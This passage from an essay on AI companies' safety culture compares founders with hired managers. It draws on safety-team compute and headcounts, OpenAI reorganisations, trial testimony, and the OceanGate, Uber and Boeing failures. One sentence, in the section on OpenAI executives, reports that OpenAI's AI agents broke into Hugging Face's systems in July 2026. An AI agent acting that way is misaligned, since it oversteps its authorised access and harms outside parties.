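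According to the newsletter Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team received about 1% or 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. This is compatible with the third reading if the percentages refer to the same baseline. But OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, within a year of announcing it, so the team never reached a fourth year, when it could have received the rest. OpenAI could have spent the rest through other teams. It did not respond when Kahn asked for comment.

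Another possible explanation is that everyone at OpenAI was short of chips. Kahn's sources knew how often the company refused one team's requests, but his article gives no refusal rate for other teams, so it can't show whether safety research did worse than product work, for example. Five sources said the problem got worse after the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. All of them spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or shares. Leike's public complaint that his team had been "struggling for compute" is stronger evidence because he put his name to it, although he had just resigned.

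I would not need Altman's personal refusal for this to count as a lesson about founders.

Neither McGrew nor Murati founded the company, and Kahn did not report who gave them their priorities. Sutskever was the founder who mattered most to the team. Kahn's sources said he was the only member with enough political influence to win arguments over computing power. He stopped working at OpenAI after he voted to fire Altman and Altman came back. The team's budget had depended on his standing, so it suffered when he lost it.

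### Counting safety staff

Headcount is another way to compare what companies spend on safety. Olson (2026) sought staffing figures for her Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The companies would not provide them, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. According to Mint's reprint of the column, the firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. The count did not include Meta.

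Glass.ai defined safety broadly, including security work, efforts to prevent chatbots from worsening users' mental health, and research on keeping AI aligned with human values. It also counted some people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Counting them seems inconsistent with Olson's description of the 373 as full-time workers, and would make the estimate too high. But a search of public profiles misses anyone who doesn't describe their job online, which would make the estimate too low.

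OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce the risks of advanced AI, because safety is part of every key team's work. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams. xAI did not reply.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since an engineer who spends half the week on safeguards may not have "safety" in her title. But the companies could settle the matter by publishing their own numbers and definitions. Even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the true share would be under 7%. Anthropic's 119 people are nearly 5% of the 2,500 employees Amodei mentioned in February, and the other three companies' 254 are about 3% of the remaining employees. The gap fits Anthropic's reputation, but it is small, and its safety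 staff and total headcount figures come from different sources.

Headcount is also a poor measure of what people achieve. Olson noted that about a dozen people did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a share of a Nobel Prize, and that one person was the main author of the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour. She cited these as signs of how little the companies invest in projects they boast about. They also show that a small team can do important work if it has the computing power and authority it needs, and a count of LinkedIn profiles doesn't measure either.

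### Where safety staff sit

OpenAI has repeatedly closed or moved its safety teams. It closed the Superalignment team and assigned its roughly 25 members to other groups. It then closed AGI Readiness, a team that studied the risks of AGI and was especially worried that a few companies would control most of its power. Rosie Campbell, who worked on that team, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that she learned at the end of 2024 that the company would dissolve it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The newspaper's account of her testimony also dates Superalignment's closure to late 2024, but Kahn reported the closure at the time, in May 2024, so his date is more reliable. OpenAI later closed a third team, Mission Alignment.

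In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety department under its research organisation. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, citing an internal note to staff, reported that Johannes Heidecke, who had held leading safety roles, was leaving and that Saachi Jain would temporarily replace him. The department would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the merger would let safety engineers influence model development, product design and launch decisions much earlier. OpenAI kept a separate head of preparedness, who deals with possible severe risks.

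Chen's argument has support from outside OpenAI. After the Superalignment team closed, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating it from other researchers may have been a mistake from the start, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them" dynamic. A safety researcher in a separate department may learn of a strange result from a report a week before launch, when changes are hard to make, rather than over lunch with the people training the model.

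One argument against merging is that an executive responsible for both research progress and safety can settle conflicts between them alone, and the chief executive may never hear about them. The Information made a related objection in 2024, that the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power. A separate team also has its own name, leader and budget, which makes it easier for outsiders to see when it lacks resources. Outsiders noticed that Superalignment was short of computing power, but nobody could have seen this if the same researchers had been scattered across five product groups.

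Merging may also change which questions people study. OpenAI offered members of AGI Readiness the chance to move to other jobs in the company, but Campbell left because she saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about. She testified as a witness for Musk's lawyers, who wanted OpenAI to look bad, but her point is plausible. A product team has much more obvious use for someone who can test the next model than for someone who studies concentrations of power.

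Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a different explanation when Leike resigned. They wanted rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", which Kahn understood as a move away from theoretical work on future models and towards testing the ones under development. On this account, OpenAI changed its mind about which research makes AI safe. That position is reasonable, because theories about systems that don't exist yet are hard to check, but it also suits a company with products to launch. The reorganisations alone can't show which motive mattered more.

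A better test is what happens when a safety employee under Glaese wants to delay a launch that her researchers want. Staff will conclude that the merger gave safety more influence if the launch is delayed, and less influence if it goes ahead and the employee's next performance review is worse, regardless of the organisation chart.

### The example founders set

In April 2026 the New Yorker published a profile of Altman based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. He told the magazine that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of traditional AI safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* presented this as his explanation for why so many safety researchers had left OpenAI. According to Tech Brew, he added that the company would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the New Yorker asked to interview researchers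 working on existential safety (preventing human extinction), an OpenAI representative seemed not to recognise the category.

Altman made the remark himself, which is unusual because it doesn't obviously benefit him. An employee could reasonably conclude that people who talk like Leike have limited prospects at OpenAI. But Altman may only have meant that he dislikes arguments that rely on theory and imagined catastrophes. He could still care a lot about testing. The representative may not have known who worked on what.

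Altman also defended his habit of changing his mind. He said that some people want a leader who never wavers, but that AI changes too quickly for that. The Decoder gave the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that Altman publicly warned was too dangerous to release in full. A few years later, he gave everyone free access to far more capable models. That could be a sensible response to evidence if the harms he feared from GPT-2 turned out to be small. But evidence should sometimes make a founder more cautious, and if every change of mind makes the next launch easier, employees will learn to treat safety commitments as temporary.

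When employees objected to OpenAI's work for the Pentagon, he told them bluntly that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." In context, he seems to have meant the government's choice of operations, which employees of a supplier could hardly expect to control. Some OpenAI employees may have heard a broader instruction to keep their objections to themselves.

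The trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026 produced evidence about honesty at OpenAI, which matters for safety because directors and executives depend on accurate reports of test results. Natasha McCauley, a former director who voted to fire Altman, testified that the board had heard of a "toxic culture" in which others were "copying" his dishonesty, The Mendocino Voice reported. This is almost exactly what Schein meant by role modelling, but McCauley was repeating what others had told the board. Murati testified from her own experience that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

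Altman replied on the witness stand that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). He also argued that becoming a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. The jury sided with him against Musk, but it was deciding Musk's legal claims, not whether OpenAI's staff had picked up bad habits from their chief executive. McCauley and Murati had both been on, or close to, the other side of a bitter fight with him, which is a reason to discount their accounts somewhat, but they independently described similar behaviour.

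Musk presented himself at the trial as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. According to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), an OpenAI employee testified that Musk called him a "jackass" for challenging Musk over AI safety. This resembles Schein's example of a leader who retaliates against a critic, and it would have taught bystanders to keep quiet. But the witness worked for the company Musk was suing, and the incident isn't direct evidence about xAI.

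The evidence about xAI concerns its products, such as the sexualised images that Grok could produce, more than Musk's behaviour in the office. Musk controls xAI so completely that he bears more responsibility for its priorities than any other founder here does for his company's. Even so, a bad product could result from several different safety norms. Staff may have warned him and lost the argument, they may have found the problem too late, or nobody may have looked for it.

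Hassabis's influence at Google DeepMind is hard to separate from Google's. A spokeswoman told Olson that safety had always been a top priority and that an extensive team worked on it across the company, but companies routinely state such values. Hassabis's greatest public success was a scientific project with obvious benefits, and ambitious researchers at DeepMind may learn from his example that careful science earns status. Whether they also learn that delaying a product can earn status does not depend on Hassabis alone, because he reports to Pichai.

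The best-documented example Mark Zuckerberg has set for his staff comes from social media. Meta long resisted shareholders over children's safety, then reached a settlement in August 2026. Employees who watched this may have concluded that the company gives way on safety only when it has to, although its lawyers may have advised it to concede nothing while it faced legal claims. Zuckerberg has put Alexandr Wang in charge of Meta's AI work, much as Schein's founder B left his companies to managers he trusted. The habits of Meta's AI researchers may therefore depend more on Wang than on Zuckerberg.

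## Founders and professional managers compared

No study compares founders and professional managers on safety in AI companies. A professional manager is an executive hired to run a company that others founded. Of the five companies, only Google has one as its overall chief executive. If Google were safer or more dangerous than the others, the reason could just as easily be its age, its size or its products. The useful evidence comes from other industries, where researchers have counted injuries and pollution incidents, and officials have investigated fatal accidents in detail.

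### How long founders stay in charge

Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, studied 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s for *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008). By the time the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive, and fewer than a quarter still led their company when it went public. Wasserman also reported that four out of five founders who stepped down did so under pressure.

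His earlier research on internet companies found that success made a founder's replacement more likely. The risk rose once the company finished developing its first product, and again after it raised a new round of funding. A company with a product needs people who can sell and support it, and new investors often want a say in who runs it.

Simple comparisons between founders and hired chief executives are misleading because other things often change around the time a founder is replaced. If a company becomes less careful in the year after a hired chief executive arrives, the new leader may be responsible. But the company has probably also acquired customers, deadlines and impatient investors that year, and the founder would have faced them too.

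Founders who still run large companies are also an unusual group. *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) points out that companies may replace founders who fail to adapt to managing a large organisation. Dario Amodei, who led Anthropic from its founding to its stock-market listing, is an exception by Wasserman's figures. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk hold so many votes that shareholders cannot remove them, so the fact that they are still in charge is weaker evidence that they adapted well.

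### The case for founders

Supporters of founders expect employees to accept a costly delay more readily from the person who started the company than from someone who joined last year. A 2013 meta-analysis of leadership style and safety behaviour by the psychologist Sharon Clarke gives this idea some indirect support. She found that transformational leadership, in which a leader inspires people with a shared purpose, was mainly associated with voluntary acts such as raising a concern. Active transactional leadership, in which a leader sets clear rules and watches for mistakes, was important for getting people to follow the rules.

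Amodei's fortnightly talks look more like transformational leadership. They may encourage people to speak up, but somebody still has to check that the testers ran every test, and a hired manager may do that as well or better. Clarke compared leadership styles rather than founders and managers, and many hired managers are inspiring.

ISHN's *New research links CEO behavior to workplace safety culture, injuries* (2016) described a study in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* which found that chief executives affected how often front-line workers got hurt, but only indirectly, contrary to common belief. Chief executives influenced the safety climate among senior managers, which then affected supervisors and, through them, the workers. If AI companies work the same way, a founder's concern about danger will affect testers only if the executives in between share it.

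Founders may also think further ahead. Lee and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, who found that founder-led companies, mostly from the S&P 500, invested 22% more in research and development and had 38% higher capital expenditure. They also cite Villalonga and Amit, who found in 2006 that investors valued founder-managed Fortune 500 companies more highly relative to their assets. These results are consistent with founders being patient, but also with founders liking to build things. Neither study measured safety. At an AI company, most capital spending goes on chips and data centres, which can be used to build a more dangerous model as easily as a better safeguard.

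The claim that founders have better technical knowledge is harder to test. According to Lee and colleagues, other scholars have argued that founders know their companies better and have closer ties with employees, but there is little evidence for this. Founders also don't always have more technical knowledge than managers. Amodei and Demis Hassabis are researchers who could probably spot a badly designed safety test, but Sam Altman, also a founder, came to OpenAI from investing in start-ups.

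The most important argument for founders is that they can refuse revenue. A founder with enough votes will keep his job if he turns down a large contract and then misses an earnings target, while a hired chief executive may lose hers. Researchers reported in Claims Journal (2026) that chief executives who had experienced disasters early in life tended to run safer workplaces. Their companies were more likely to invest in safety programmes and reduce excessive workloads. The association was strongest where the chief executive was powerful relative to the board, where pressure to meet earnings targets was intense, or where unions were weak.

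The study suggests that power lets a careful leader act on his values, and it would presumably let a careless one do the same, though the study didn't compare founders with hired managers. Zuckerberg's voting majority protected him when he resisted shareholders on children's safety, and it could also have protected him if he had put children's safety ahead of revenue.

### The case against founders

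The best-supported objection to founders is that they are overconfident. Lee and colleagues compared founders and professional managers who ran S&P 1500 companies between 2008 and 2012, using four measures:

- how many negative words they used on Twitter
- how many negative words they used on calls with investors
- whether their companies' earnings forecasts turned out too high
- whether they held on to share options that they could have exercised at a profit

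Founders looked more confident on all four measures. The forecasts are the most convincing evidence because anyone can compare them with what the company earned, while a cheerful tweet may only be salesmanship. Holding on to options implies that founders thought the market undervalued their companies. They may have known something that investors didn't, but that would not explain why their forecasts were too high.

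Lee and colleagues cite two surveys, one of 219 entrepreneurs and managers and another of 108 people running new ventures, which both found that founders were more confident. *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?*, based on a large survey of Chinese chief executives, found that founders took more risks than hired executives. The gap was smaller among younger chief executives and those who also chaired the board.

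Overconfidence about earnings differs from overconfidence about danger. Amodei's stated odds of a very bad outcome from AI are hardly optimistic. But a founder can believe that AI is extremely dangerous and still overrate his own company's ability to handle it. This may be worse for safety than general optimism, because a founder who fears the technology then has a reason to build it first.

Both sides of the argument appeal to the founder's emotional attachment to the company. Lee and colleagues note that founders often see their companies as their "babies or legacies". *Founder CEOs and corporate environmental violations* (Abebe and Acharya, 2022) treats this attachment as a reason for founders to prevent misconduct that would damage the company, while critics treat it as a reason to defend a flawed product. The same founder could promptly fix a fault he found himself but deny one that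 somebody else found.

Critics also worry that nobody will contradict a founder. At AI companies, the evidence on this is mixed. Investors complained that Amodei rarely listens to people outside his inner circle. But *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe how OpenAI staff made Greg Brockman, a founder, give way. Staff who are hard to replace may feel free to argue with anyone, while employees at most companies have more to lose and may fear a hired manager as much as a founder.

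### Injuries and pollution

Two statistical studies come closer to the question of safety, and they disagree about founders. *Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?* (2021) examined injury and illness records from 2002 to 2011, using 31,924 observations that each covered one workplace for one year. Workers were injured or ill more often at companies whose chief executive had "ownership power". According to Safety+Health's *‘Powerful CEOs seem to be better positioned to foster safe workplaces’*, the researchers linked this kind of power to whether the chief executive had founded the company.

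The same study found the opposite for chief executives who also chaired the board. Their companies had 1.75 fewer injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time employees. The researchers reasoned that chief executives benefit personally from low injury rates and that powerful ones are better at making employees take safety seriously. This plausibly explains the result for chairs, but it makes the result for founders harder to explain, since founders are usually powerful too. Zuckerberg and Musk are both founders and chairmen, so one finding suggests more injuries at their companies and the other suggests fewer.

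*Is Occupational Injury Risk Higher at New Firms?* (Seabury, Mendeloff and Neuhauser, 2014) found little overall link between a company's age and its risk of injuries that led to lost working days. In its data on single-site Pennsylvania companies from 2001 to 2005, newer companies seemed slightly safer, if anything. This makes it less likely that any extra danger at founder-run companies comes from their being younger, but doesn't rule it out, because the Pennsylvania companies were mostly much smaller than those in the founder study.

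Abebe and Acharya studied major environmental violations at S&P 1500 companies between 2009 and 2018. Founder-led companies were less likely to commit a violation and committed fewer of them, but as companies got older, founder leadership became associated with more violations. They attributed this to founders becoming less able to prevent misconduct as their companies age and grow. If AI companies follow the same pattern, Anthropic, founded in 2021, should benefit more from having its founders in charge than Meta, founded in 2004.

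The two studies could both be right. Pollution can cause a public scandal that damages the founder's legacy, while a worker's broken wrist usually stays out of the news. But neither study assigned founders to companies at random, and both counted fairly ordinary harms. Catastrophic failures are too rare to count this way. An AI company could have very few injured employees and no pollution fines while training a model it cannot control.

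The evidence that hired executives respond to accountability is stronger. The Delaware Supreme Court's 2009 Gantler ruling made executives who are not directors more legally accountable. Shen, Yerramilli and Zou (2021) found that injury rates then fell at workplaces owned by companies incorporated in Delaware, relative to similar workplaces owned by companies incorporated elsewhere. This design is better than a simple comparison of founders and managers because a court changed the rules for one group of companies at a known date. The result suggests that how safely professional managers behave depends partly on who can punish them for behaving unsafely.

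### OceanGate

OceanGate, an American company co-founded by Stockton Rush, took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. In June 2023 Titan imploded during a dive, killing Rush and the other four people on board. After a two-year investigation, the U.S. Coast Guard concluded that the deaths were preventable (*Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). It found that the main causes were OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection of the vessel, and it also blamed a toxic workplace culture, gaps in regulation and an ineffective process for protecting whistleblowers.

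In 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, raised concerns about the safety of Titan's carbon-fibre hull. Rush fired him. Lochridge took his complaint to the federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints, but it did not stop the project. The Jerusalem Post reported that the company had fired or threatened staff who questioned safety. It also reported that Rush set the alert thresholds for Titan's monitoring system himself and opposed an audible alarm.

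The monitoring system recorded the hull's strain and the sounds it made under pressure, and was supposed to warn the crew before the hull failed. According to the Coast Guard, OceanGate should have analysed and acted on data the system produced during the 2022 expedition. The company did not act on the data and carried out no preventive maintenance before the 2023 season. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025) separately found that OceanGate's analysis of such data was flawed. The company had already dismissed one of the people most likely to argue about what the system's readings meant.

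Rush appears to have had several of the advantages that people attribute to founders. He had a degree in aerospace engineering, had run the company for years and could impose his own vision on it. He also had a stronger incentive to be careful than almost any executive, because he went down in the submersible himself. His decisions therefore probably came from sincere error rather than greed, and he seems to have arranged the company so that nobody could correct him.

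Rush was also under commercial pressure. The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight* reported that OceanGate was short of money and stored Titan outdoors over the Canadian winter, where temperature changes damaged the hull. The investigators concluded that Rush had "exhibited negligence" and said he might have faced criminal charges if he had lived. The Maritime Executive (2025) reported that they also criticised the company's intimidation tactics and stressed the need for proper corporate governance.

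OceanGate shows how a founder can defeat safety checks, but not how often founders do so, because careful founders whose submersibles return safely don't become the subject of two-year Coast Guard investigations.

### Uber's self-driving unit

Uber replaced a founder with a professional manager shortly before a fatal crash. Co-founder Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive in June 2017. Dara Khosrowshahi, whom the board hired from the travel company Expedia, replaced him at the end of August. On 18 March 2018, less than seven months later, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a 49-year-old woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona.

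The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) criticised both Uber's self-driving unit and the car's operator, who was supposed to take over if the system failed. The unit had poor procedures for assessing risk, did not supervise its operators properly, and had done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention while the car drove itself. The investigators traced all three problems to an inadequate safety culture. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, as calling the actions of the car and its operator "symptoms of a deeper problem".

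The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed the company's failings only as contributing factors. A critic, writing on their website Visual Expert, finds this surprising because the NTSB accepted much of the evidence against the company. The criticism is reasonable because people find it hard to keep watching a machine that almost never needs intervention, and a company that relies on them to do so should expect some to fail.

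There had been plenty of earlier warnings. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. Most were minor, but in one case an operator had to take control to avoid a head-on collision. Arizona's authorities had collected no safety information from companies testing such cars, so they could not have noticed a pattern.

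Kalanick started the self-driving programme and ran Uber for about half of the period covered by the 37 incidents, so the culture Khosrowshahi inherited may have contributed to the crash. But some of the decisions came after Kalanick had left. In autumn 2017 the unit reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which left nobody to notice if that operator looked away. There is no public evidence that Khosrowshahi made this decision himself, and as the new chief executive of a company with thousands of employees, he may not have heard about it.

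After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads, later put a second operator back in its cars, and began to build a formal system for managing safety. The same hired chief executive was in charge at the time of the crash and during these changes, so the crash seems to have changed the unit's behaviour more than replacing the founder did. This fits the idea that a company's early habits outlast its founder, though the investigation could equally have forced a founder to make the same changes.

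### Boeing

Boeing shows that professional managers can also run a company where employees are afraid to raise safety problems. Its founder, William Boeing, left in 1934. After two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Congress ordered a review by outside experts in 2020. Their report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, appeared in February 2024.

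The panel that examined Boeing's safety culture included FAA officials and representatives of airlines, unions and other aerospace companies. According to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*, the panel conducted more than 250 interviews and reviewed over 4,000 pages of documents. Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety. Training and procedures changed so often that they confused employees. The Senate Commerce Committee highlighted the finding that people across the company did not thoroughly understand its procedures for managing safety.

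The panel paid particular attention to Boeing employees who do some of the FAA's aircraft certification work on its behalf. They represent the regulator but depend on Boeing for their pay. Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) reports the panel's finding that Boeing had changed how these employees were managed, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. The panel also found that managers could still punish them through their salaries, or by ranking them lower when the company decided whom to furlough.

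As Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun urged employees to "use their voices to speak up". This was sensible advice, but an employee whose manager could cut her salary had good reason to ignore it. Edgar Schein thought employees learned more from pay and promotion than from official messages. An AI company would have the same problem if the head of a product team decided the bonuses of the people who test that product.

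Boeing is weaker evidence against professional managers than it looks. Hired managers ran the company for most of its history, including the decades when it earned its reputation for engineering, so having a professional manager can't explain why its culture got worse. A lack of technical knowledge among its leaders doesn't explain it either. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive during both 737 MAX crashes, was an engineer who had spent his career at Boeing.

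The panel's method may have been better suited to finding problems than to measuring a decline. It examined one company at one time and was not asked to investigate any particular accident. Its conclusions were still specific enough for the FAA to act on. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

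The panel addressed nine recommendations wholly or partly to the FAA, so it wanted changes from the regulator as well as from Boeing's managers. OceanGate mostly avoided regulators, and Arizona's regulators asked Uber for no data. In all three cases, people outside the company failed to correct its leaders in time, whether or not a founder was in charge.

### Hired executives at OpenAI

Founders and professional managers run most AI companies together. Founders usually keep the top job, make the main research decisions, and hire executives to sell products, manage finances and run daily operations. This could give a company both a founder's independence and a manager's discipline. It could also leave managers with targets to meet and too little authority to refuse a founder.

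At OpenAI, Altman is chief executive and Brockman is president. In December 2025 the company hired Denise Dresser, a former chief executive of the messaging company Slack, as chief revenue officer. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue chief Denise Dresser to step down; Dali Rajic named successor* reported that she later took on duties from Brad Lightcap, a long-serving executive who had moved to "special projects".

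In November 2026, The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reported that Brockman had called Dresser in August, eight months after she joined OpenAI, and told her that her time at the company was ending. But when Dresser announced her departure, she told her team that she had made "the difficult decision to leave" to pursue other opportunities and was working with Brockman on a smooth transition, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s executive exodus continues*.

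The two accounts are compatible, because companies often let executives describe a dismissal as a decision to leave. Dresser also had reason to be polite, since she still had to reassure customers and colleagues. The Information's account is more revealing, but it relies on reporting about a private call. If it is correct, a founder who was not the chief executive had the power to remove one of OpenAI's most senior hired managers.

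OpenAI replaced Dresser with Dali Rajic, who had been president and chief operating officer of the cybersecurity company Wiz. His background fits Brockman's interest in cybersecurity, but it doesn't show that Brockman removed Dresser for safety reasons, and she was responsible for revenue, not for testing models. Still, other hired executives will have noticed how quickly she left. An executive who expects to last less than a year has little time to learn which of the company's habits are dangerous, and may avoid opposing a launch that a founder wants.

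A removal like Dresser's could also be good for safety. If a sales executive were pushing OpenAI to sell a model before its safeguards were ready, a founder who could overrule or dismiss that executive would help. The power can help or harm safety depending on how it is used, and there is no public record of Brockman using it in such a case.

Many other senior people left OpenAI in 2026. Financial Express listed a dozen, including Dresser and Lightcap. Fidji Simo, the hired chief executive of OpenAI's applications business, moved to a part-time advisory role. The list also included Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns* reported one more departure, that of Voss, who ran sales in the Americas and had also come from Salesforce. She resigned after five months, a week after Dresser left.

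It's hard to say whether OpenAI's turnover is high, because nobody has compared it with that of similar companies. Brockman said that the departures weren't "atypical" and that OpenAI gets more attention than other companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says Hugging Face Incident Was A Window*. He has an interest in saying so, but he may be right. Business Today found no single cause for the departures. Departing executives mentioned health, personal reasons and plans for new companies, while earlier reporting by The Information pointed to Altman's management style, turf wars, burnout and demands over pay.

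Founders at OpenAI also leave some important decisions to people they hired. According to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026), Brockman said in September 2026 that allocating computing power was the hardest problem at OpenAI and that he tried to do as little of it as possible himself. Two executives who did not found OpenAI, chief research officer Mark Chen and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, decide where computing power for research goes.

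Delegating this decision has advantages, since Chen and Pachocki know the research better than a president who also deals with customers and investors. But they are also responsible for producing better models, which need the same chips as safety research. When Ilya Sutskever was at OpenAI, the Superalignment team had a founder who could argue for its share of the chips. Now that the safety department belongs to Chen's research organisation, a safety researcher whose request Chen refused would have to appeal to someone above him, perhaps Brockman, who prefers not to make such decisions.

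Brockman told the same interviewer that a culture of facing risks and uncomfortable questions was "absolutely prevalent" at OpenAI, but he was describing a company he helped found. He gave better evidence when he said that OpenAI had slowed several runs and painfully overhauled many of its processes after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Slowing runs is better evidence because it gives competitors time to gain ground. But the changes followed the break-in, so they show how founders and hired managers responded to a failure that neither had prevented.

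## What growth does to a founding culture

When Anthropic had about 50 employees, a founder could have met alone with each of them for half an hour in a total of 25 hours. With 5,300 employees, the same meetings would take 2,650 hours, more than a year of 50-hour weeks. In a large company, most employees never see what a founder notices, funds or gets angry about, so they miss the lessons that Edgar Schein thought mattered most.

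TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes a decision that Anthropic's early employees witnessed. In the summer of 2022, the company finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Dario Amodei had seen. He worried about the consequences of releasing it, so the company kept testing it instead. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

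Fewer than 1% of the people who worked at Anthropic in autumn 2026 can have been there when it made the decision. The rest have only heard about it. A new engineer might conclude from the story that Anthropic gives up money for safety, or that it hesitated and a competitor took the market. Amodei told TIME that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

Growth also puts managers between founders and staff. If every manager has eight direct reports, a company of 50 needs one layer of managers between the chief executive and the most junior employees, and a company of 5,300 needs four. At the larger company, managers at all four layers have to pass on a founder's concern about danger for it to reach a junior tester.

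Some of the managers in those layers learned their habits elsewhere. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reported that Rahul Patil, from the payments company Stripe, had replaced co-founder Sam McCandlish as chief technology officer and oversaw all of Anthropic's engineers. Vitaly Gudanets came from Netflix to run information security. Mike Krieger, the chief product officer at the time, had co-founded Instagram. They knew how to run large systems for millions of customers, a skill that a group of researchers had to learn from others. They may also have been used to products that a company can fix after launch.

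Newcomers can have different motives too. Anthropic's first employees joined a company that had no product and that few people had heard of. By November 2026 nearly all its employees were millionaires, according to a New York Times article quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*. The article described the staff as more concerned about what AI will do to people than about money, and this may also be true of recent recruits. But applying to Anthropic used to be fairly good evidence that someone cared about its mission, and it is weaker evidence now that the job can make people rich.

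Large companies also divide into specialised groups with their own norms. Tom's Hardware Italia's *Queste nove persone proteggono il mondo dall'IA* described Anthropic's societal impacts team, nine people who study how AI is changing society and aim to publish "inconvenient truths" about it. They came to the office five days a week, went to the gym together and had met one another's mothers. This closeness let them disagree freely. The team had kept something like a start-up's culture in a company of more than 2,000 people, but its candour doesn't automatically spread to the engineers who decide whether a model is ready.

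### Simulating how a culture passes to newcomers

In *Keeping the Faith* (1991), the organisational researchers J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll used a computer simulation to study how a culture survives when its members keep changing. They gave each simulated employee a score for how fully that person shared the values management wanted. Three processes changed the average score:

- Hiring: applicants arrive with different scores, and a selective employer takes those who already score highly.
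- Socialisation: managers and colleagues pull each employee's score towards their own values, and newcomers are easier to influence than people who have been there for years.
- Turnover: people leave, and those who fit badly are more likely to go.

The growth rate determined how many people the company hired beyond replacements for those who left. Harrison and Carroll then adjusted the settings to resemble familiar kinds of organisation, such as Japanese-style companies with careful hiring and long careers, or fast-growing entrepreneurial companies.

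In most runs, the average score settled at a steady level even when turnover was high. Under some conditions, rapid growth and high turnover could even make a culture more stable, partly because the people who leave are often those who never accepted the culture, as in Benjamin Schneider's cycle, and new recruits are easier to win over than disaffected veterans.

A stable culture can still be weak, because the average may settle at a low level. The score also measures agreement with management, not safety. If managers stop caring about danger, good socialisation will spread their indifference just as efficiently.

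In *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (2006), Harrison and Carroll applied the model to shrinking companies, top management teams, mergers and terrorist organisations. They concluded that entry, exit and growth are central to shaping a culture, and that studying socialisation alone misses some surprising effects. For example, in their simulations, merged companies blended their cultures faster if they shrank and more slowly if they grew. By that reasoning, Google Brain and DeepMind would have blended their cultures sooner after merging if they had stopped hiring.

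In *The dynamics of cultural influence networks* (2002), Carroll and Harrison simulated employees who all influenced one another, with stronger ties between those who were culturally similar. Surprisingly, higher turnover strengthened the network when influence depended on having joined at the same time. A large intake of recruits might therefore form a close group quickly, but they could be learning the company's norms from one another rather than from anyone who knew the founders.

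These results all depend on the model's assumptions. *Shape up or ship out* (Kitts and Trowbridge, 2007) reports further experiments on why the model behaves as it does and how far the published conclusions hold. Nobody has fitted the model to data from an AI company, so it is most useful for deciding what to measure.

### A company that doubles every year

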